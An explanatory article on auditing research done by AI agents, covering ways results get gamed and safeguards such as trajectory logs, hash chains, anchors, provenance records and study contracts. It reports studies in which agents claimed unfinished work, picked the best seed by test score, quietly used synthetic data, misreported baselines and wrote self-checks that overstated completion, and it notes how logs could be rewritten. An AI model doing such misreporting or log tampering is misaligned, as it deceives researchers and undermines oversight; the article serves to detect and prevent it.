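# Checking research done by AI agents: logs, reruns, independent replication and audits

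## What can go wrong in research done by AI agents, and what checks exist?

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs code, and reports results with little supervision. Most consist of a large language model and a program that connects it to tools, such as a command line and a web browser. The model repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. Research agents work mainly in machine learning, mathematics and the computational sciences, where a whole study can be done on a computer. Checking their work means finding out whether a reported result is real and whether it supports the agent's conclusion.

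### From question to paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, describe a workflow of four stages: hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and, in some systems, simulated peer review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested such a workflow. They gave each agent the central question of an unpublished paper that its human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent also had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, credits for graphics processors, a virtual machine and open access to the web, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature, set up the processors, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset a paper without human intervention. The human authors then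 reviewed the two papers and rejected both. The science was poor, but the work looked complete, and one agent supplied a single script to regenerate every result in its paper.

People still do much of the work at AI companies. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its coding agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. When people leave the work to agents, output grows quickly. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a short statement of scope and a standing instruction to make progress. Within weeks the agents had written more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months.

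An agent that works this way controls both the result and the evidence for it. It chooses the experiments, writes the script that computes the score, decides which outputs to save and picks the numbers for the paper. If the scoring script has a bug, the same wrong number appears in the logs, the tables and the text, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Human researchers also control their own evidence, but Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that journals and conferences assume the author has checked the work and answers for it, which makes peer review a second check. When an agent produces more than its operator can read, the work reaches reviewers without the first check.

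Outsiders often lack the materials they need to check research done by AI agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) catalogued what the developers of 24 research systems had made public. The developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution traces that someone else would need to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### An example, and the terms it needs

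In an invented example, an agent works on image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". It proposes a new loss function, the measure of how wrong the classifier's answers are that training minimises. The agent reports that the new loss function raises test accuracy from 81.0% to 83.0%, which is 200 more correct answers on 10,000 test pictures.

The agent's *metric*, or measure of success, is accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly. The *baseline*, the existing method used for comparison, is the same classifier with a standard loss function. Its accuracy is 81.0%.

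Researchers divide their examples into three sets. The classifier learns from the *training data* by adjusting its internal parameters. The researcher uses the *validation data* to compare versions and choose settings, and sets the *test data* aside until every choice is final, then uses them to measure the result. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues split a dataset into 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test examples.

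*Singularity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents train other models, records an example of validation. The agent Opus 5.5 tested successive versions of its model on 56 tasks held out from training, and submitted the version from step 98 instead of the final one from step 111. Such a choice favours whichever version happened to do well on those 56 tasks, so its score on them is probably a little too high, and a fair measurement requires data that played no part in the choice.

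A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In the example, it fixes the classifier's initial parameters and the order of the training pictures. Two runs of identical code with different seeds usually end at slightly different accuracies. Whole runs of an agent also vary, sometimes by a lot. In one comparison of coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that a researcher would need about 21 runs of each version to detect a particular model upgrade, and between 39 and 113 to tell the agents apart on one model.

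### Six kinds of gaming

Here, *gaming* means getting a good reported result without achieving what the result is meant to show, whether or not anyone intended it. The 83.0% could be gamed in six ways.

**No run produced the number.** A paper may report 83.0% even though the training run crashed or never started. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An AI judge compared the 135 submissions with their code and logs, and flagged false claims of completed work in 68. That count depends to some extent on the judge. A second AI judge regraded 30 of the submissions and passed 12 on integrity, while the first had passed 6 of the same 30.

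Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), who did the regrading in *Beyond fabrication*, also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One agent had credited its proposed method with the baseline's score, and another had reported a single seed's result as an average over three. The annotators found no source for the other six, which doesn't prove that the agents invented them, because an agent may compute a value and never save it. The 83.0% in the example could easily be a real number from the wrong run, such as the accuracy on the training data.

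**Test labels leaked into training.** If the agent's script loads every file in a folder, and some of those files hold test pictures with their correct labels, the classifier can memorise the answers. Suppose a share *f* of the test pictures leaked, and the classifier gets all of those right and 81% of the others. Its accuracy is then *f* + 0.81(1 − *f*), which reaches 0.83 when *f* is about 0.105. About 1,050 leaked pictures out of 10,000 would therefore account for the entire gain from 0.81 to 0.83. Luo and colleagues tested two open-source research systems for this fault and found that neither looked at the test data during training. In the newer and broader *Into the Unknown*, though, the judge flagged 23 submissions for using held-out data during development.

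**The number is the best of 40 seeds, chosen on the test set.** Suppose the new loss function changes nothing, and accuracy scatters around 81.0% from seed to seed in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points. The highest of 40 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. Since 2.16 × 0.93 is about 2.0, the best seed will average 83.0% with no improvement at all. (With a standard deviation of 0.3 points the spurious gain shrinks to about 0.65.)

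In both systems that Luo and colleagues examined, the mechanism that picked which experiments to report had access to the test scores by design, and it favoured high ones even when the training or validation results were weak. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a similar pattern in InnovationEval, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and disclosed the selection in passing or not at all.

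**The baseline was poorly tuned.** A classifier's accuracy depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training. The agent might try 30 learning rates with its new loss function but run the standard loss function only once, at the default rate. If it had tried 30 rates with both, the standard loss function might have reached 82.8%, leaving a gain of 0.2 points, even though every number in the paper was genuine. Ding and colleagues list a weak baseline among the things an agent's claim may rest on instead of a discovery. A cruder fault is misreporting the baseline's score, which the judge in *Into the Unknown* found in 15 submissions.

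**The code doesn't match the paper.** For example, a paper may attribute a result to a new loss function when the code also trains the new classifier for twice as long, or multiplies the new term by zero so that it has no effect. Lee and colleagues found mismatches in 90 of the 135 submissions, more than any other integrity failure they recorded. Many of the discrepancies look small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a paper that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, another that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine, and a third that described a model term the final simulation never applied. How much a mismatch matters depends on whether the undescribed part of the code produced the result.

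**The number is right, but the claim is broader than the evidence.** The agent correctly measured 83.0% on one dataset with one type of classifier, then wrote that its loss function "improves image classification". The gain may vanish on other images. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, coding agents tuned a program on one year's data, and their gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year. An overly broad claim can pass every form of reproduction because the number comes out right each time.

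### Gaming without intent

All of this can happen without the agent meaning to deceive. An agent that mistakes noise for progress and keeps whatever looks good will select results that are due to chance. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' interpretations of their experiments with the logged results. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the results that agents interpreted as improvements beat the best earlier result in the same run. The agents still built later experiments on 91% of these supposed improvements.

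Weak self-checking has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had accepted limited or even contradictory evidence as proof that the work was done. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments at two settings but wrote a launch script that covered them at only one. It then built its completion check from the script's list instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started.

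Intent can't always be dismissed. The InnovationEval transcripts show that agents were aware of their selective reporting, and *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents fabricate or misrepresent results under pressure to complete a task. But whether an agent meant to mislead matters little to someone deciding whether to use the new loss function. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat most of the unsupported numbers they found as a record-keeping problem, and they propose generating the paper's numbers from the result files instead of retyping them.

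### Rerun, reimplementation and replication

*Reproduction* here means trying to obtain a reported result again on the same data, through either a rerun or a reimplementation. In a *rerun*, someone runs the agent's supplied code from scratch on a clean machine. In a *reimplementation*, someone writes new code from the written description of the method, without seeing the original code. *Replication* tests the same claim on new data or new tasks.

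For the loss function, a rerun means running the agent's training script again and checking whether the result is still 83.0%. A reimplementation means writing new code for the loss function from the paper's formula and training on the same pictures. A replication means training classifiers on different pictures to test whether the new loss function still beats the standard one.

Authors use these terms differently. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ask agents to rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and call this replication, though in the terms above it is reimplementation. The benchmark also includes a rerun. The agent must submit a script with its code, and the graders execute that script on a fresh virtual machine (Scale, *OpenAI's PaperBench*).

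Any such attempt can end in the wrong verdict. A *false confirmation* is a verdict that a result holds when it does not, and a *false refutation* is a verdict that a result fails when it is sound.

### The checks

Many of the faults above are hard to see in a finished paper, so several checks rely on records of the study. A *trajectory log* records the agent's messages, commands, file changes and outputs in time order. A *provenance record* links each reported number to the run, code and data that produced it, so a reader can trace a figure such as 83.0% to a specific training run.

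A *snapshot* is a fixed copy of the code, data or software environment. It is identified by a hash, which is a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. An *expected-run manifest* is a list, fixed before the study starts, of every run that the agent must account for at the end. If the agent plans 40 seeds for each of two loss functions, the manifest has 80 entries, and if the agent reports only 79 results, it must explain the missing one.

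Reruns and reimplementations test the result itself. A person can carry them out, and so can a *reproduction agent*, which is a separate AI agent whose job is to reproduce another study's result.

Another safeguard is *sequestered test data*, which are test examples that the organisers store where the research agent cannot read them. The agent submits its finished classifier, or the classifier's answers, and a separate service computes the accuracy.

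Finally, people can examine some of the studies themselves. In a *random audit*, they choose studies at random so that they can generalize their findings to all the studies they chose from. In a *risk-targeted audit*, they choose the studies most likely to be faulty, based on warning signs such as an unusually large gain or a gap in the log.

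## What do logs and code reveal that the finished paper hides?

Reviewers at journals and conferences mostly judge the finished paper, sometimes with the code attached. To measure what an auditor misses this way, Luo and colleagues asked a language model whether research projects produced by AI agents contained a particular fault. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code.

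### An auditor with and without the logs

The projects came from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a study from idea to written paper. Luo and colleagues invented a classification task for them, because a language model may already have seen the answers to any public one. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, which the classifier should accept only if it meets every condition in a hidden rule. A rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth shape is red" or "an even number of squares".

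The audit covered four faults: choosing datasets that are easy to do well on, letting test data into training, reporting whichever metric looks best, and running many experiments and reporting the one with the highest test score. For each fault, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Some faults, such as leakage and metric misuse, were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To create a leak, they edited an agent's code so that the training set included the test set, then changed the logs to match.

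The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. For each project it received the task description, the paper and a few rules for spotting the fault in question, such as checking that the agent used the test data only once, after training ended. In the second condition it also received the trajectory logs and the code. It answered yes or no and gave its reasons. Each cell in the table shows the figure for the paper alone, followed by the figure for the paper with logs and code.

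| Fault | Accuracy | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering choice of datasets | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% | 0.61 → 0.76 |
| Test data in training | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% | 0.46 → 0.81 |
| Flattering choice of metric | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% | 0.45 → 0.74 |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% | 0.41 → 0.69 |
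| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% | 0.48 → 0.75 |

The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. With logs and code, the auditor flagged 313 of the 400 faulty projects, a recall of 78%. It also flagged 120 sound projects, so 313 of its 433 flags were correct, a precision of 72%. The resulting F1 is 0.75.

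The auditor missed 87 of the 400 faulty projects even with all the material available. Its false alarms would be a bigger problem where faults are rare. If 100 studies in 1,000 had a fault, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound studies, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

A newer model might do better, but the researchers told this one which fault to look for and made sure that the planted leaks showed up in the logs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not catch faults that don't appear in the logs. In the paper's appendix, the prompt for selection by test score oddly ends with a question about data leakage. If the auditor received that wording, its weakest result may partly be due to being asked the wrong question. Because the auditor never received logs without code, we can't tell from the experiment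 how much each contributed.

### Data that the papers did not mention

The same researchers found a fault they had not set out to study. To test for leaks, they had flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set without telling the agents. Even a classifier that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will disagree with the flipped labels, so its accuracy should be at most about 80% or 70%. A score well above that limit suggests the classifier has seen the test labels.

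In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy above the limit. It reported 100% in three of them and 97.5% in the fourth, where the limit was 70%. But Luo and colleagues found no leak when they read the code. The system had been given a script that loaded the full dataset, but in those four runs and one other it had used only part of the data or generated its own. The final papers sometimes left this out.

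Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. In one, the agent tested its classifier on part of the supplied data and scored 71%, just above the 70% limit. In the other, it made up a synthetic dataset, and its reason, recorded in the log, was faster training or prototyping. The reported accuracy in that run was 66%, which would not have made a reader suspicious.

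### Comparing the write-up with the work

Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the AI judge's verdicts on the 135 follow-up papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark to get a broader view of how papers depart from the work behind them. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had marked each paper against integrity criteria, such as whether the described method matched the code. Of its 2,376 marks, 469 were failures.

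The failures were mostly mismatches between the paper and the work. Criteria on whether the code matched the paper failed 52% of the time, and criteria on whether reported numbers could be traced to recorded outputs failed 38% of the time. Criteria on hard-coded results and on the use of outside code each failed 1% of the time. The judge seldom recorded selective reporting (5%) or dishonest baselines (8%), but these low rates don't prove that the faults are rare. A judge has to compare many runs to detect them, whereas it can spot a wrong number of training passes from a single line.

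The agents differed widely. The table gives each agent's failure rate, as scored by the judge, and the share of its numbers that a separate checking program could trace to a source.

| Agent | Code–paper mismatch | Untraceable numbers, per the judge | Numbers traced by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | 8% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 14% | 14% |
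| Six other agents | 56–84% | 39–58% | 8–17% |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote the program because a simple automatic search for a reported number in the agent's files can't show whether it came from the right run. One paper reported 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but the only match in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

To check a number such as 83.0%, the program first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to it. It then scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the sentence or table cell containing the number, so an entry labelled "new loss, test accuracy" scores higher than one labelled "baseline, training accuracy". Finally, it repeats the search with ten nearby decoys, such as 82.8% and 83.2%. It certifies the number only if the best score exceeds both a fixed threshold and the score of every decoy.

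To test the program, two of the researchers labelled numbers by hand without seeing its verdicts. After they excluded settings and extraction errors, 211 numbers remained, of which 158 came from the right source and 53 did not. A plain search accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. The program certified only 7 of those, but it also certified only 78 of the 158 supported ones. Of the 126 uncertified numbers, 80 were supported, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further and doesn't show that a number is wrong.

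Claude Opus 5.5's row looks odd for a related reason. The judge had only two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers, so it checked a few headline figures, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly. The program tried to trace every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the agent's other numbers are harder to trace, but call this a hypothesis. Their figure for GPT-6 Astra is also shaky, because the program finished on only four of that agent's submissions that had numbers to check.

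The judge was fairly consistent across four repeats, giving the same answer on 90% of criteria and changing its overall integrity verdict for only 11 of the 135 submissions. Claude Opus 5.5, the second judge, regraded 30 of the submissions and matched its grades on 81% of integrity criteria. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since most criteria pass. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.38, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

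The second judge was more lenient, and nobody has settled which judge was right where they disagreed. Both found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents, which eases the concern that the first judge, itself an OpenAI model, favored them. Lee and colleagues also compared the judge with scientists, and it agreed with them on 104 of the 125 major weaknesses that its criteria covered. But the scientists were reviewing papers, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the judge read code and logs.

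### What the log of the loss-function study would show

In the invented study of the loss function, each of the six ways of gaming the 83.0% figure would leave a different trace in the log and code.

If no run produced the number, the log contains no finished test of the new classifier with that score. An auditor might instead find a crash partway through training, or 83.0% reported as training accuracy. But a missing entry is evidence only if the log is complete, and the records often aren't. Lee and colleagues found that 128 of their 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the required files or records, which included training logs for each seed and lists of attempted work.

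When test labels leak into the training data, no error message appears. The agent's script loads a folder, training runs normally and accuracy rises. The evidence is in the line of code that selects the files, or in a count of training pictures that is 1,050 too high. If the agent instead started from a downloaded classifier that had already been trained on the test pictures, the log would show only an ordinary download.

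Where the agent picked the best of 40 seeds, each log entry also looks normal on its own. The log holds 40 test scores scattered around 81.0%, and the paper reports only the highest. An auditor has to collect all 40 and compare them with the paper. This may be why Luo and colleagues' auditor found selection by test score less often than any other fault.

Code that doesn't match the paper is easier to find, if someone compares the two. The log might show 200 passes through the training data for the new classifier and 100 for the old one, while the paper says both had the same training. A settings file might set the weight of the new loss term to zero.

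Nothing in the log marks a baseline as poorly tuned. An auditor can find the unequal effort by counting the learning rates the agent tried, which were 30 for the new loss function and one for the standard one. But the log can't show that the standard loss function would have reached 82.8% with proper tuning, because the agent never ran those experiments.

If a paper claims a general improvement but reports results on only one dataset, a careful reader can catch the overly broad claim without the log. The log helps only if the agent tried other datasets, saw no gain and left them out of the paper.

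### Can anyone read the logs?

Logs are only useful if someone reads them, and they are long. One of Lee and colleagues' agents, Kimi K3, recorded a median of 4,409 steps per submission. Few people will read that much, so the reader is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) considers the objection that the same problems then return, because someone has to evaluate that model too. It answers that searching a limited stretch of log for one specific behaviour is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read logs competently.

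The auditor in the experiment by Luo and colleagues was much better with the logs and code than without them, though it was far from perfect. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that evaluates AI agents, used automated log analysis to find that an agent distributed with the benchmark TAU-bench had real benchmark questions among the worked examples in its instructions. The evaluators had already finished testing that agent, and they removed its results.

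*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) says that much of what practitioners know comes from informal experiments and anecdote. It lists as an open question whether a model reads logs less accurately when it looks for several behaviours at once. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for examining long agent runs, warns that language models used to read the logs can give overconfident answers, and that human reviewers can then read too much into the results.

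An auditor's error rate can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an OpenAI model read scientific programs eight times each and counted a program as flagged if the model objected in any reading. When the instructions opened with the whole research problem, the model flagged 88% of the defective programs but also 69% of the correct ones, in some cases because a program carried out only one step instead of solving the entire problem. When Dong rewrote the instructions around that single step, the model flagged 73% of the same defective programs and 36% of the correct ones.

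Language models are bad at finding some faults, however good their instructions are. Dong gave the same auditor small data tables with planted errors, and it missed the duplicated rows in all 20 tables that had them. A leak of test pictures into the training folder is a similar problem. A short program that compares the files will find exact copies more reliably than a model reading a list of the files.

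Programs have the opposite weakness and miss a wrong number when every document repeats it. Dong showed this with a set of short reports, each with a results file and a run log. In 49 cases the documents contradicted each other or the log, and a program that traced every number to its source caught them all. In 25 others, Dong had written the same wrong number into all three documents, and the program caught none. The language model flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the correct answer from the code. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be sound, but eight of those flags pointed to real mistakes Dong had made in building the reports. The calculations in this test were small enough to do by hand, but nobody can work out a trained classifier's accuracy by reading its code. If an agent wrote an invented 83.0% into its log, results file and paper, an auditor would probably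 have to run the code to find out.

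## How can a record be kept that the agent cannot alter or leave incomplete?

The first safeguard is to have a separate program keep the log and to give the agent no write access, so that it cannot enter an invented result such as 83.0%. Hashes can then reveal later changes to the log, and links can connect each claim to the files behind it. To find out whether a run is missing, an auditor also needs a list of the runs that were expected.

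### Recording from outside the agent

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application records the agent's actions in a separate log, and the agent has no tool for writing to that log.

Each action adds one line to the log, giving the tool and its inputs, the time, the model in use, and the files the action read and wrote. The line also gives each file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

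The application can't always detect directly what an action did. When the agent edits a file with the editing tool, the tool call includes the file's name, and the application labels the link between action and file "observed". When the agent runs a training script, the application receives only the command, so it compares the working folder before and after. It labels these changes "observed" too, or "inferred" if another action could have made them. If the model's output is the only evidence for a link, the label is "declared".

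The hashes also show when a notebook entry has gone out of date. If the agent fixes a bug and regenerates a figure, the application flags the entries that cite the earlier version. The agent can add a new entry to replace an old one, but it can't erase the old one.

Brueckner and colleagues list several gaps in the log. It leaves out work that the agent sends to rented remote machines. A very fast command can finish before the application has scanned the folder. The application also does not detect a rewrite that preserves a file's size and modification time. When the agent hands work to a helper agent, the application reconstructs that work afterwards from the helper's own record. If the helper passes the work on again, the application does not detect it.

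The log's location may be a bigger weakness. The log is a plain-text file in the project folder, and the agent runs commands with the researcher's permissions. The agent has no dedicated tool for rewriting the log, but it could probably do so with a shell command, unless the application protects the file in a way the paper's main text doesn't describe. Storing the log on a machine the agent can't reach would be safer.

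### Making changes visible

A *hash chain* exposes changes to a log but doesn't prevent them. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. (Brueckner and colleagues call their notebook "hash-chained" in the paper's title, but the main text describes appended lines and hashed files, with no hashes linking entries.) Here is a chain of three entries from the invented study of the loss function, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

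| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New loss, seed 1: 80.6% | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | New loss, seed 2: 81.0% | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | New loss, seed 3: 81.3% | 7c02 | e95b |

Suppose someone changes the 81.0% in entry 2 to 83.0%. The hash of entry 2 is now, say, 19d8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c02. A program that recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with another entry also causes a mismatch.

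Changing entry 3, however, does not break the chain, because no later entry contains its hash. Someone who controls the whole log can also change entry 2, put its new hash, 19d8, into entry 3 and recompute every hash that follows, so that the forged chain is consistent.

The remedy is to give another party a copy of the latest hash, called an *anchor*. If a journal received the hash e95b when the third run ended, any rewritten version of the chain will end in a different hash, so the journal can tell that it isn't the original.

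In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each of these layers adds. They generated a log of 10,000 artificial agent actions and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two entries. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final entry.

The researchers then grouped the entries into batches of 100 and computed a single hash for each batch with a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. With the roots stored, their program caught every edit, deletion and reordering. It still caught none of the ten forks, in which a forger keeps a second, consistent version of the log that departs from the original at some point. It caught all ten once the researchers anchored the roots on a public blockchain.

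The tree also lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the others. For a batch of 100, the auditor needs the entry and about seven hashes to recompute the root. To expose the removal of a whole batch, Bindschaedler and colleagues chain the batches as well. The value they anchor for batch *t* is

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}),

where H is the hash function, M_t is the root of the batch's tree, R_{t−1} is the value for the previous batch, and ‖ means joining the two end to end.

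A research group may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one for disputes between parties who haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. If a laboratory and a journal already trust the same timestamping service, using it may be cheaper and simpler. For internal checks, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough. The researchers compared these options only in theory.

An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. An attacker who takes over the recording machine can falsify everything from that moment on, and can rewrite whatever the machine has recorded since the last anchor. If the agent takes one action per second and each batch of 100 actions is anchored, the attacker can rewrite up to 100 seconds of past work. An operator could also delay an anchor on purpose, so someone has to check that the anchors arrive on time.

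### Snapshots of code, data and environment

The result of a run also depends on files outside the log. *Content-addressed* storage names each file by the hash of its contents, so a log entry that includes the name identifies the exact version of the file. Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, works this way. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* that Git could also store the record of an agent's research.

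In the loss-function study, the entry for each run would contain the hashes of the training script, the training pictures, the test pictures and a file listing the software versions. If the agent later edits the script, the new version gets a different hash and the old version stays in storage. Someone still has to keep the files, because if the only copy of a file is lost, its hash proves that it existed but the file can't be recovered from it.

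A record can easily omit the software environment. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) whose listed software could still be installed. Only 1,203 ran without error, and 879 gave the original result. The most common cause of failure was a missing or unusable software library.

K-Dense BYOK's log doesn't capture library versions, the Python version or random seeds. Researchers at the company that makes the application call this the most important gap to close. In their own comparison of three research platforms on 20 prompts, K-Dense BYOK delivered an environment record for all 20 and the other two delivered none, but the agent wrote those records itself. The application also doesn't hash files larger than 512 MB. It records only their size and timestamp, which is weak protection for a large training set.

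### From a claim back to its evidence

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes provenance with three kinds of objects. An *entity* is a thing, such as a dataset, a script or a number. An *activity*, such as a training run, happens over time, using some entities and generating others. An *agent* is the person or program responsible. In the example, the 83.0% is an entity that a test run generated from the trained classifier and the test pictures, and the research agent is responsible for the run. These links form a *provenance graph*, which a reader can follow backwards from the number.

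Research software kept records of this kind before language models existed. Ding and colleagues describe the Robot Scientist, a 2000s system for yeast genetics that logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form.

A provenance graph shows how the system produced a result, but Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that it doesn't show whether the evidence supports the claim. They describe a study by The AI Scientist that aimed to reduce the computation needed for training while maintaining accuracy. The new training schedule increased both accuracy and computation, yet the system's paper claimed improved training efficiency and cited the accuracy figures. That claim would be wrong even if a reader could trace each of those figures to a real run.

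Yin and colleagues propose giving each claim its own record, separate from the text of the paper. In their example, an agent claims a gain of 4.2 percentage points, but its experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The claim's record links to the log and to the exact row and value in the table of metrics. A checking program compares the claim with this evidence and attaches the verdict "unsupported". A reviewer could then ask for every claim that failed its check or has no evidence, instead of reading thousands of logged steps. If the agent corrects the claim, the old version and its verdict stay in the log.

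The proposal depends on accurate links and reliable checks. If the research agent chooses which table row to attach to a claim, the link is only the agent's assertion, and the checker may compare the claim with the wrong number. Yin and colleagues don't assume that checkers are always right, and their design lets a person review a claim.

### When the record is intact but false

A matching hash proves that a record hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but the record may have been false from the start. If the agent's script prints "test accuracy 83.0%" without testing anything, an outside recorder will still store that line. The hash chain will make later changes to the line detectable, and the anchor will show that it existed by a certain date.

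The simplest defence is to check that evidence for a claim exists. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on eight small computing tasks, mostly from machine learning. When the agents were only instructed to reflect on and criticise their work, they claimed success on all eight tasks, and Chen could verify none of the claims. Verification required a finished run in MLflow, a program that records machine-learning runs, with the required files attached. But logging to MLflow was optional in this version of the test, so an agent that did a task properly and logged nothing would count as having made a false claim. The missing evidence therefore doesn't show that all eight claims were untrue.

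Chen then added two gates. Before a task runs, three agents check that the plan names the run, the metrics and the files that would prove success. After the task, a program looks in MLflow for the named run, metrics and files. With both gates, seven of the eight tasks passed, and the first gate blocked the other because that task's plan contained placeholder values.

Chen reports that the second gate alone left false claims in two of eight tasks, and concludes that both gates are necessary. But in the paper's case studies of those two tasks, the second gate rejected both claims, and the first gate's benefit was to avoid wasted computing. The evidence is also thin because Chen ran each version only once on the eight tasks. The paper's tables give different counts, five and six, for the tasks that passed with the second gate alone, and its descriptions of some tasks conflict.

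EviBound's second gate checks that the files exist and, if the plan specifies a range for a metric, that the logged value falls within it. A script that logs an invented accuracy in that range would pass.

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) checks whether an agent's files look like the products of real training. Agents in this benchmark try to improve on the published results of 48 machine-learning projects. One program scans their code for suspicious patterns, such as a fixed number where a calculation should be, or the words "dummy" and "fake". Another checks that the saved model meets a minimum size (1 to 50 MB) and that the training log shows a minimum number of batches of training examples (10 to 200) and a minimum fall in the loss (0.01 to 0.1). The files must also have recent timestamps, and the logged metric must match the one the agent submitted. A language model then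 reads the full record of the run and passes or fails it.

When the models worked inside a standard agent program, the auditing flagged 33% to 48% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and 9% to 11% of those by GPT-5, both models from 2025. It flagged none when they worked inside a program that Moukpe and colleagues had built. The researchers didn't measure how often their checks flag honest runs or miss gaming, so we can't tell how close these figures are to the true rates. An honest run that trained a very small model could fall below the size limit and be flagged. An agent that knew the thresholds could avoid being flagged by writing a log in which the loss falls convincingly.

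### Accounting for every planned run

Even a truthful record can be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no gap in the chain. They suggest that special hardware could prove that the software passing commands to the agent's tools is the approved version. This would make the software harder to bypass, but they haven't built it.

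A log of every action the agent took can't show that it skipped a run, because a run that never started leaves no entry. To notice the missing run, an auditor needs to know the plan. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose writing the plan into a *study contract* that a person approves before the work starts. The contract states the question, the scope of the intended claim, the data, the methods to compare, the metrics and decision rules, and the evidence that the claim requires. It also includes a list of expected runs, a record of who approved the study, and rules for changing the plan. The agent may propose changes but can't approve them.

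In their example, the manifest lists 24 runs and 20 succeed. The final account must cover all 24, including the four failures. A retry of a failed run counts as another attempt at the same run, so the total stays at 24. The contract also fixes in advance how to treat missing results, and it need not require dividing every average by 24.

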